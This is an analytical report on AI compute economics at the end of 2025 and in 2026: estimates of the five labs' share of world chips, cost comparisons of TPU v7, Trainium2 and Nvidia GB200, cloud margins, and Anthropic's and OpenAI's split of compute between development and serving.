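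The remaining 26% to 42% of Trainium2, or about 0.24 to 0.39 million H100e, would then have gone to other AWS customers, other companies' models on Bedrock, and Amazon's own models and products. There is too little evidence to divide it further. Epoch AI says it doesn't know much about the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's own frontier AI work, and that either could be using a lot of compute. Amazon's own use of Trainium2 is very unlikely to have exceeded 0.4 million H100e, but the company also owned more than a million H100e of Nvidia GPUs, some of which it may have kept for itself.

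### The five labs together

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimated part of Google's chips |
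| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimated part of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chips at its Memphis sites |

Spending offers a check on the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At typical rental prices, that corresponds to about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the estimate from power. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion, or 42% as much as OpenAI, although its power capacity was supposedly 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and that TPUs and Trainium are cheaper to rent. OpenAI's memo may also have been wrong.

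The central estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, that is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. If they take two, the world total drops to 12 million. Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, which lowers the five labs' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Epoch AI's finding that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute holds in both cases, though only narrowly in the second.

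The rest went to recommender systems, smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and AI for images, video, biology and robotics, among other uses. The labs' share is probably rising, since OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

### Models that cloud companies host

Epoch AI counts the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude as Anthropic's, but leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's GPT models.

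Epoch AI estimates sales of Claude through cloud partners from what Anthropic paid those partners. In 2025 it paid them $360 million, reportedly about half of the gross margin on these sales. If the margin was 40–80%, the partners received 20–40% of the revenue, so total sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch uses roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of what Anthropic earned from running its models. On that estimate, serving these customers took only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute, because most of its compute spending went to research and training. If sales were $1.8 billion, the share would be closer to a fifth.

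The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud companies may have grown since. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that applying its own accounting rules would cut Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion by $8 billion. Epoch infers from this that OpenAI thought the share was somewhat more than a quarter by then.

Microsoft may have had up to 0.4 million H100e of chips for GPT models. One reason to leave them out is that OpenAI can't move them to research. Another is that a new agreement in April 2026 ended OpenAI's share of the revenue from them. Including them at the end of 2025 would raise the five labs' share of running compute to 41% with a one-quarter delay, and to 51% with a two-quarter delay. Whether the labs used more than half of the world's compute could therefore depend on whether these chips are counted.

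### When TPUs leave Google

Google's share of the world's AI compute included every TPU until 2026, when the company began selling the chips as hardware, as *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July. By October, the systems it was placing in customers' own data centres were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). The infrastructure company Crux AI will also offer TPUs, as will Oracle, the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. Oracle's first TPUs are due in 2027, according to 鲍.

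If a bank rents a TPU from Oracle, Google appears in the statistics only as the chip's designer. The TPU's share of world compute can then grow without Google or DeepMind gaining any compute.

Anthropic is the largest known buyer of TPUs. In March 2026, Broadcom's Hock Tan spoke of supplying it with 1 GW of TPUs that year. At about 1,700 watts each, that is roughly 600,000 TPU v7s, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic would own 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026, although lenders may end up legally owning some of them.

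Even a sale of that size would open only a small gap between the share of the world's compute that runs on TPUs and the share in TPUs that Google owns. If TPU deliveries in 2026 come to 8 million H100e, about a quarter of a world total of 33 million, TPUs would make up about 22% of the world's stock at the end of the year, and Google-owned TPUs would make up 19%. The gap should widen in 2027, because Google expects to book only a small part of its TPU sales in 2026 and far more the following year, according to Statementdog.

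Google is also renting chips from others. In July 2026, its executives described third-party capacity as a costly short-term way to meet large customers' needs, and in October it was due to start renting 110,000 Nvidia GPUs (about 0.28 million H100e) from SpaceX. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its Memphis sites in mid-2026, but renting one whole data centre to Anthropic left about 1.1 million for its own lab, SpaceXAI. Google's rental would reduce that to about 0.8 million unless SpaceX installs replacement chips quickly enough.

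## What Google and Amazon save by using their own chips

Google and Amazon save money on their own chips mainly by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. A TPU v7 costs Google about a third as much as a GB200 GPU. But Google also has to pay for servers, networks, buildings and electricity, so an hour of TPU time costs only about 44% less than an hour of GPU time, according to SemiAnalysis. Amazon pays even less for each Trainium2, but the chip is much slower, so Amazon saves less per unit of computing power. The size of its saving is also harder to establish.

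### What the chips cost to make and to buy

The seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, links a chip's cost to its price:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and for $4,000 at 75%.

According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, each B200 contains about $2,900 of memory, and packaging adds $1,100. The two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic make up less than 15% of the cost. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer, the disc it cuts these pieces from. A wafer has room for about 60 of them. If 60% work, each good one costs about $470, so the two in a B200 cost about $940.

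Failures account for much of the rest. Epoch assumes that 5% to 35% of finished packages fail their tests, and the memory and silicon inside them are lost. At a 20% failure rate, this adds nearly $1,000 to the cost of each good GPU. Epoch's full range for the cost of a B200 is $5,700 to $7,300. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

A GPU that costs Nvidia $6,400 to make would sell for $32,000 at an 80% margin. Nvidia's company-wide margin is closer to 75%, partly because it sells most Blackwell GPUs inside larger assemblies, which probably have lower margins.

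The table compares the three chips, using Epoch AI's estimates of costs and prices.

| Chip | Cost to make | Price to the data-centre owner | Price per H100e | Price per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 (one GPU) | $6,400 | $33,000–42,000 | $14,700 | $4,700 |
| TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | $5,100 | $1,600 |
| Trainium2 | – | $4,000 | $6,100 | $1,400 |

The GB200 price includes half of the superchip's CPU and some of the server parts that Nvidia sells with its GPUs, while the TPU price covers only the chip module, without networking. A B200 without the CPU would be a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's estimate of its production cost and a margin of 75–80% imply a price of $25,000–32,000, or roughly $11,000–14,000 per H100e. That is still more than twice the TPU's price.

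Amazon's $6,100 per H100e is also more than twice what Nvidia spends to make the same computing power, so Trainium2 saves Amazon money only because Nvidia's markup is so high. But Trainium2 is the cheapest of the three chips per unit of memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis considers this a good fit for Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. Writing those answers is inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

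### What the design partners earn

The price Google pays depends on Broadcom's margin on custom chips, which Broadcom doesn't publish. In early 2024, Broadcom's Hock Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75%. During 2025, executives consistently said the margin was lower than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%. On an earnings call in early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said AI chips would earn about the same margin as Broadcom's other semiconductors, which earned 68% that quarter. Epoch AI takes this to mean 60–65% and uses a range of 50–65% in its model.

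The next table shows how much the dispute matters, assuming that a TPU v7 costs $5,050 to make.

| Broadcom's margin | TPU v7 price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $9,200 | $3,900 |
| 55% | $11,200 | $4,800 |
| 60% | $12,600 | $5,400 |
| 65% | $14,400 | $6,200 |
| 75% (Nvidia's level) | $20,200 | $8,700 |

Whichever of the disputed Broadcom margins is right, Google pays less than half of Nvidia's $14,700 per H100e. The table also casts doubt on the research firm's $8,000 price for the v7, which would give Broadcom a margin of only 37%, well below even the figure that Tan rejected.

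Amazon's partners earn less because Amazon does more of the work. Its Annapurna engineers design Trainium3's circuits, and the Taiwanese firm Alchip turns them into a physical layout and designs the package. SemiAnalysis reports that the chip has two production versions. For one, Alchip buys the components from TSMC. For the other, which accounts for most of the chips, Annapurna buys them directly, so Alchip can't add a margin to their cost. Amazon also makes its partners compete. Marvell designed Trainium2 but took too long and had trouble with part of the package. It then lost the Trainium3 contract to Alchip.

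Trainium2 might not have been worth making if Amazon had bought the finished chip from a partner. A partner that bought $4,000 worth of parts and resold the chip at a 60% margin would have charged Amazon $10,000. That is about $15,200 per H100e, slightly more than for a GB200.

Amazon also gets discounts on other parts of the server. Astera Labs, which makes switches and signal boosters, gives Amazon the right to buy its shares at $20.34 each once Amazon has bought enough of its products. SemiAnalysis estimated that by September 2025 these rights were equivalent to a discount of about 23%. Amazon has a similar deal with the cable maker Credo, and its rights to Credo shares became worth more than the cables it had to buy to earn them. These discounts depend on share prices, so Amazon may not get similar ones again.

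### Why a cheaper chip saves less than its price suggests

Total cost of ownership is the hourly cost of a chip, including its purchase, networking, the data center building, power and financing. Most of these costs don't fall just because the chip is cheaper.

This rough calculation of the effect uses Epoch AI's average costs per gigawatt, which are $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the site. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts, so its share of the server and network cost is about $54,000, including $37,000 for the GPU itself. The table assumes that the TPU and Trainium2 require the same spending per watt as the GB200 on everything except the chip. According to Epoch AI, the TPU needs about 1,740 watts and Trainium2 about 871 watts.

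| Cost per chip | GB200 | TPU v7 | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | $37,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Rest of the servers and networks | $17,000 | $14,000 | $7,000 |
| Land, buildings and utilities | $25,000 | $21,000 | $10,500 |
| Total to build | $79,000 | $47,000 | $21,500 |
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.92 | $1.06 | $0.47 |
| Cost per H100e-hour | $0.76 | $0.45 | $0.72 |

The hourly costs spread the price of the servers over five years and that of the buildings over 30, close to the lifetimes Amazon gives. They include financing at 8% a year and electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The calculation assumes a PUE of 1.2 and average power use of 70% of capacity.

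The TPU is 68% cheaper than the GB200, but the complete installation is only 41% cheaper. The saving per hour is slightly larger, at 45%, because servers wear out sooner than buildings and so make up more of the hourly cost. The table's estimate of $26,000 for the chip, its server and its network is close to the price of the TPUs that Anthropic is buying in finished racks, which cost about $25,000 each.

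Trainium2 saves barely anything per H100e in this calculation, because it needs more watts than a GB200 for the same computing power, and therefore more building and server equipment. Amazon probably pays less than the average for that equipment. If the rest of its servers and networks cost half as much as the table assumes, Trainium2 would be about 25% cheaper than a GB200 per H100e-hour. Per unit of memory bandwidth, it is about 32% cheaper even without that adjustment.

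In a more detailed estimate from November 2025, SemiAnalysis found that a TPU v7 cost Google 44% less per chip-hour than a GB200. The estimate uses the prices Google pays and includes the network that connects the TPUs. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the margin Nvidia earns on the whole system, including CPUs, switches and cables. Since the v7 has a slightly lower peak speed, the saving per H100e-hour is about 39%.

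### The cloud provider's margin

A lab inside Google can use TPUs at Google's own cost, which SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* calls the internal cost of ownership. An outside customer pays the external cost, which includes the seller's margin.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 per TPU-hour, up to 30% less than the cost of running a GB200. That implies about $2.29 an hour for the GB200 and, with Google's 44% saving, about $1.28 for Google's own TPUs. Both figures are higher than those in the table above, probably because they include staff, repairs and other running costs. At $1.60 an hour, the 600,000 TPUs Anthropic is renting would bring in $8.4 billion a year. That is consistent with SemiAnalysis's $42 billion estimate of the deal's value, which would equal five years' rent.

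Google therefore earns a margin of about 20% on Anthropic's rental. The last row below applies the same margin to a lab that rents GB200s.

| User | Chip | Cost per chip-hour | Cost per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, for its own work | TPU v7 | $1.28 | $0.55 |
| Anthropic, renting from Google | TPU v7 | $1.60 | $0.69 |
| A company running its own GPUs | GB200 | $2.29 | $0.91 |
| A lab renting GPUs at a 20% cloud margin | GB200 | $2.86 | $1.13 |

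On these figures, Google's own lab gets computing power for about half what the lab renting GPUs pays. The gap could be wider, since cloud margins can exceed 20%. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) reports that AWS had sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an operating margin of 39%. That margin covers all of AWS's services, and the margin on rented AI chips may be much lower.

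The internal price can understate what TPUs cost Google. When customers want more TPUs than Google has, Google gives up $1.60 in rent for every TPU-hour that Google DeepMind uses. That lost rent is then the real cost, so Google saves nothing by avoiding the cloud margin.

### Whether cheaper hours mean cheaper results

A chip that costs 40% less per hour saves nothing if it does 40% less work in that hour. As a rule of thumb, SemiAnalysis assumes that Nvidia GPUs reach 30% of their advertised peak speed in training. It thinks Anthropic can reach 40% on TPUs, partly because Google advertises more realistic peak speeds. Nvidia bases its peaks on clock speeds that the chips can't sustain. Even in tests meant to show them at their best, Blackwell GPUs reached only between 70% and 80% of their peak.

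The next table shows how Anthropic's saving changes with the TPU's utilisation, if the TPU costs $1.60 an hour and the Nvidia chips stay at 30% utilisation. The GB300 costs about $2.71 an hour, based on SemiAnalysis's figures.

| TPU utilisation | Cost of useful training compute, compared with GB200 | Compared with GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% higher | 4% lower |
| 30% | 24% lower | 36% lower |
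| 40% | 43% lower | 52% lower |

SemiAnalysis's headline figure, the 52% saving in the bottom right corner, depends on two choices that favour the TPU. SemiAnalysis assumes higher utilisation for the TPU than for the GPU, and it compares the TPU with the GB300, which costs more than the GB200 but is no faster in 8-bit arithmetic. If utilisation is equal and the comparison is with the GB200, Anthropic saves 24%.

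Utilisation depends heavily on who writes the software. SemiAnalysis reports AWS's claim that Trainium3 can reach 20–30% of its 16-bit peak with AWS's standard tools and over 40% with hand-written code. These figures are for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A customer without the engineers to write that code could lose a third or more of the chip's useful output.

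*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measures inference on TPU v7s and Nvidia GPUs, using Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. It uses 8-bit numbers on both chips and prices the TPU at what an outside buyer would pay.

| Speed for each user | TPU v7's cost per token compared with B200 | Compared with B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 34% lower | 49% lower |
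| 100 tokens per second | 19% lower | 34% lower |

At the lower speed, the TPU also produced about 5% more tokens per second than either GPU. At most other speeds it produced fewer and was cheaper only because its hourly cost was lower. In the 20-token test, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin on the TPU, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At a total response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper than the TPU.

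These tests favour the TPU in some ways. Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to tune for its new software, and its engineers spent hundreds of hours on it. The same effort might achieve less on other models. A TPU v7 multiplies numbers in blocks 256 wide, and some models split part of their work into pieces only 64 wide. That part can use at most a quarter of the chip's arithmetic units. Nvidia GPUs work in smaller blocks and lose little on such models.

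Nvidia responds to cheaper chips by arguing that buyers should compare cost per token instead of hardware prices. The reasoning is sound, but the tests it cites compare the B200 only with the H100, another Nvidia GPU. Against the TPU, the argument works best for Nvidia's large racks. Ibarra and colleagues also tested a GB300 rack that used separate groups of GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. At medium response times, it delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar than the TPU, even with the TPU priced at Google's internal cost. Google has used the same technique for its own models for years, but its software for outside customers doesn't fully support it yet.

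Nvidia is also ahead when operators run models with 4-bit numbers, which the v7 can't process directly, though using them lowers answer quality somewhat. Google's saving is therefore well supported for training and 8-bit inference, but outside customers who can use 4-bit numbers or Nvidia's racks may save little or nothing.

Most of the evidence for Amazon's savings comes from Amazon. Its CEO, Andy Jassy, wrote in a 2026 shareholder letter that Trainium2 offered about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 was 30–40% better than Trainium2. A 30% improvement in price-performance means the same work costs 23% less. Jassy didn't name the GPUs, but if he meant H100s, Trainium3 would do about 1.7 to 1.8 times as much work per dollar as an H100. In the tests Nvidia cites, the B200 improved on the H100 by a factor of about 4.5, so Trainium3 isn't necessarily cheaper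 to use than Blackwell GPUs.

### Design costs, idle chips and newer GPUs

Nvidia has to pay its chip designers and software developers out of its gross margin, so only part of that margin is profit. Production cost estimates leave these expenses out. Nvidia's chief executive puts its spending on its modern GPU architectures and designs at more than $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's margin but has to pay for its own design work.

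Design costs hardly depend on how many chips a company makes, so the design cost per chip is lowest for the largest fleets. At the building costs above, a TPU v7 costs Google about $26,000 less than GB200s with the same peak speed. A million TPUs would save Google about $26 billion, or $16 billion if it spent $10 billion on design. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips cost about $8 billion less than GB200s with the same total peak speed, counting only the chips. A design budget as large as Nvidia's would have wiped out that saving. Amazon probably spent much less, but it hasn't published the figure.

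Software costs matter less for the largest users. Anthropic saves about $0.51 per TPU-hour compared with running GB200s of the same peak speed, or $2.7 billion a year on 600,000 TPUs. Even 200 engineers at $1 million a year each would cost less than a tenth of that. A start-up renting 1,000 TPUs would save about $4.5 million a year, enough for only four or five engineers at the same rate.

Idle chips could also reduce the saving. A company that owns its chips pays for them even when they sit idle, while one that rents GPUs may be able to hand them back. On SemiAnalysis's figures, Google could leave its TPUs idle 39% of the time and still pay no more for computing power than the owner of fully used GB200s. Amazon has less room for idle chips, because its saving is smaller and it relies heavily on Anthropic to use them. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have to find customers willing to adapt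 their software to Trainium, whereas almost any customer can use Nvidia GPUs. Neither company has this problem today. Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed.

Nvidia's release schedule is a more immediate concern. According to SemiAnalysis, the TPU v6e came close to the H100's peak speed two years after the H100, and the v7 became generally available a year after Blackwell. Each TPU therefore competes with newer GPUs for more of its life. A v7 installed in late 2026 has to compete with Rubin as well as the GB200, and SemiAnalysis's 44% figure doesn't cover Rubin.

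Comparisons among the newest chips are still largely forecasts. Ibarra and colleagues expect the TPU 8i to compete with Nvidia's Rubin racks because it can process 4-bit numbers directly, but they haven't measured either one. Trainium3 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. This matters less when a model is generating answers, because memory is usually the bottleneck and operators can store the weights in four bits and convert them to eight on the chip.

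Amazon may have to pay Nvidia for part of Trainium4, because one version will use NVLink, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips. SemiAnalysis thinks Amazon negotiated a lower price than Nvidia's usual 75% margin would imply, because Nvidia wants NVLink in as many systems as possible.

### Who keeps the saving

When Google uses a TPU for its own work, Google and Broadcom share the money that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Broadcom makes about $7,000 on each TPU v7, which is roughly $0.20 per TPU-hour when spread over five years with financing.

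When Google rents the TPU to Anthropic, the two companies share the saving. GB200s with the same peak speed would cost about $2.11 an hour to run, and the TPU costs Google $1.28. Of the $0.83 difference, Google keeps $0.32 and Anthropic gets $0.51, or about 60%. Other customers probably get less. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's price at the low end of the range it has heard, and expects Google to offer Anthropic favourable terms because Anthropic orders so much and helps improve the chips. Even so, SemiAnalysis estimates that Google earns more on this deal than cloud companies do on most large GPU rentals, and only Oracle's contract with OpenAI comes close.

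Labs that buy TPUs may keep more of the savings than labs that rent them. By September 2026, SemiAnalysis put Google's own cost at $1.03 per TPU-hour, and the results of Ibarra and colleagues imply about $1.21 for an outside buyer and $1.73 for a B200. The buyer would keep nearly three-quarters of the difference between Google's cost and the B200's. But the buyer also takes on risks that Google bears in a rental, such as failing to find a building or leaving chips idle.

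The division is less clear at Amazon. Customers saved over $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by using the company's own chips, according to 鲍, but this includes Graviton, an ordinary processor that competes with Intel's. Amazon didn't say how much of the savings came from Trainium. According to Amazon, Jassy expects Trainium eventually to save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to make its operating margin several percentage points higher than if it used other companies' chips for inference.

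The first of Jassy's forecasts requires a much larger fleet than Amazon had in 2025. At Trainium2's price per H100e, Amazon saves about $8,600 on chips for each H100e it doesn't buy from Nvidia. Saving $20 billion a year would take about 2.3 million H100e of Trainium annually, or 1.8 million Trainium3s. In October 2026, Amazon was installing AI chips at a rate of 2.25 million a year, including Nvidia's. The forecast would therefore be achievable if most of those chips were Trainium3s and cost no more per H100e than Trainium2.

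Some of the saving may reach labs that don't use the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had cut the cost of its Nvidia fleet by about 30% without installing any TPUs. It argues that Nvidia invests in labs that might otherwise switch, instead of cutting prices, because a price cut would lower its margin and alarm investors. But an investment differs from a discount because Nvidia gets shares in return. OpenAI's existing owners therefore bear part of the cost, and Nvidia might have wanted the shares even if TPUs didn't exist.

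Google may also charge future TPU buyers more. Anthropic's order for 400,000 chips comes to about $14 billion per gigawatt, while Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 implies about $26 billion. TPU 8 chips should do more work per watt, which would justify part of the increase. But $26 billion per gigawatt is the industry average for servers and networks, most of which is spent on Nvidia hardware. At that price, buyers would save money only if the new TPUs did more work per watt than the GPUs they replaced.

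## Dividing a lab's compute between development and serving customers

OpenAI split its 2025 compute budget roughly evenly between developing models and running them for users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its budget on serving customers. Both figures come from company accounts or press reports and depend on what the company counts as serving. Outsiders can also estimate the split from the number of tokens a lab's models process, but labs seldom publish that number.

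### Why "training" and "inference" overlap

Labs run a great deal of inference while developing models, so dividing compute between development and serving customers is different from dividing it between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, writing the answers that the model learns from is inference, and only the adjustment of the weights afterwards is training in the strict sense. Labs also run inference when they use models to write synthetic data (text for training other models) and when they evaluate unreleased models on long series of test questions.

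Researchers' own use of AI also uses compute. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic has told investors that AI may soon be dramatically speeding up its progress, by the company's own definition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

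It is clearer to divide compute by purpose. Development compute is what a lab uses for research, experiments and training, including any inference done for those purposes. Serving compute is what it uses to run finished models for users and customers. Development includes the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases.

The same computation can still count as serving customers for one company and development for another. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

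### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It had compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion in the first half of the year and revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the compute went to research and development and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

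A third of the $8.945 billion compute bill is $2.98 billion, so serving cost Anthropic less than 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is consistent with this. If 85% is the share of first-half revenue left after the cost of serving, that cost was about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill. If the margin also subtracts the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling Claude, the compute part of that cost was smaller.

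Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. The table combines figures from Rijo, EconoTimes and the research firm Sacra. It splits the figures for the first half of 2026 into quarters using Sacra's revenue-to-compute ratio.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
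| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 148% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58% |

The last column includes more than the cost of serving customers. Sacra points out that revenue divided by compute doesn't give a gross margin, because the compute includes work unrelated to customers' requests. If Anthropic had stopped all development in the third quarter, the 58% would have fallen sharply, even though the cost of answering a customer's question would have stayed the same.

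Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate how Anthropic divided its compute spending in 2025 as a whole. It counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as development compute. It infers serving compute from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies costs of $2.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, and it assumes that all of those costs were compute. Serving would then have been about 40% of the $6.8 billion total.

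The prospectus is better evidence for the $6.8 billion total for 2025 than for its division between development and serving customers. Anthropic's accounts show $4.38 billion of compute in the first nine months of the year, so the total would require about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter. That falls between the $2.05 billion of the third quarter and the $3.39 billion of the first quarter of 2026.

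### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's, so estimates of how it divides its compute rely on leaked or reported figures. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. About $5 billion of the 2024 total, or nearly three-quarters, went to research and development (R&D). In 2025 OpenAI split its spending roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, at about $8 billion each.

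On these figures, OpenAI's serving costs more than quadrupled in a year, from about $1.8 billion to $8 billion, while its development spending grew by around 60%. The even split is rounded from reported numbers, so the true share could just as well be 45% or 55%.

OpenAI's figures also leave out the chips, up to 0.4 million H100e, that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Including them would raise serving from 50% of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e to as much as 59% of the combined total. Anthropic's accounts include the equivalent chips for Claude, so a direct comparison of the two labs would understate OpenAI's serving share by up to nine percentage points.

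### MiniMax, Z.ai and the size of final training runs

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their compute spending. Both spent far more on development than on serving customers.

| Lab and period | Development compute | Serving compute | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 74% |
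| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3.0 billion | over half |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies are a poor guide to how the largest labs divide their compute. Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million in those six months, so it had few customers to serve. Both companies also publish most of their models, and when another company runs one of them, the cost of the chips appears in that other company's accounts.

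Their filings are more useful for the narrower question of how much development spending goes to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI estimated the arithmetic needed to train each released model, converted it to chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50–3.00 per hour. Because labs do most of the work on a model before its release, Epoch AI matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later.

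| Lab | Development compute | Final training runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the development compute went to trial runs at smaller scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. For OpenAI in 2024, the final runs cost about $0.5 billion, or 7% of all its compute spending. OpenAI's training share is therefore 7% if "training" means only the final runs, and 74% if it means all of development.

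The MiniMax figure is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI estimates that one video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute in 2025, but could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share for final runs to 12%, which is too low because the development total still includes research on Hailuo. Epoch AI also gives almost the same development total for nine months in one place and for twelve months in another. If the nine-month period is correct, the twelve-month total was higher and the share for final runs was lower.

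Another weak point is reinforcement learning, where chips run far below their peak speed because they spend much of their time generating answers. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20% in its main text but 1–10% in its appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost of reinforcement learning, so the assumption matters for models that used a lot of it. Even so, the cost of the final runs would have to more than double for them to make up half of any of these companies' development spending.

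### Free users and idle chips

Accounting rules give companies some choice in how they classify compute. Compute used to serve paying customers is normally a cost of revenue. Compute used to serve free users could be classified the same way, or as a marketing expense, since some free users later pay. An outsider who estimates serving compute from the gross margin, as Epoch AI did for Anthropic in 2025, would miss the compute used for free users if the company counts it as marketing.

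This matters more for OpenAI, which has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. It may matter less for Anthropic, which earns more than 40% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Strauss and O'Reilly, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, 2026).

Idle chips cost money too. Anthropic typically signs contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead and, until recently, mostly recorded the expense as the capacity became available, whether or not it had work for the chips. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that starts paying for its planes when they arrive, even if the seats are empty. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or how much of it is in use.

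Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on compute: $3 billion to serve paying customers, $1 billion to serve free users, $5 billion for development and $1 billion for idle chips. Serving is 30% of spending if the lab counts only paying customers, 40% if it adds free users, and 50% if it also counts the idle chips as a reserve for busy periods. These numbers are invented, but a 20-point gap could explain much of the apparent difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

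Future accounts will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic is starting to lease computing equipment directly instead of buying cloud services, and accounting rules treat such leases more like investments, with the cost spread over time. Compute expense could therefore change even if the number of chips in use stays the same.

### Counting tokens instead

The other method ignores the accounts and estimates how much arithmetic each kind of work needs. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most of it:

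serving FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens trained on

A model's parameters are its weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. Training requires the same forward calculation, then a backward one to work out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, bringing the total to 6. Both rules leave out the arithmetic for relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long documents.

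Dividing by the speed that a chip really achieves gives the time needed:

H100e-hours = FLOP ÷ (1,979 trillion × utilisation × 3,600)

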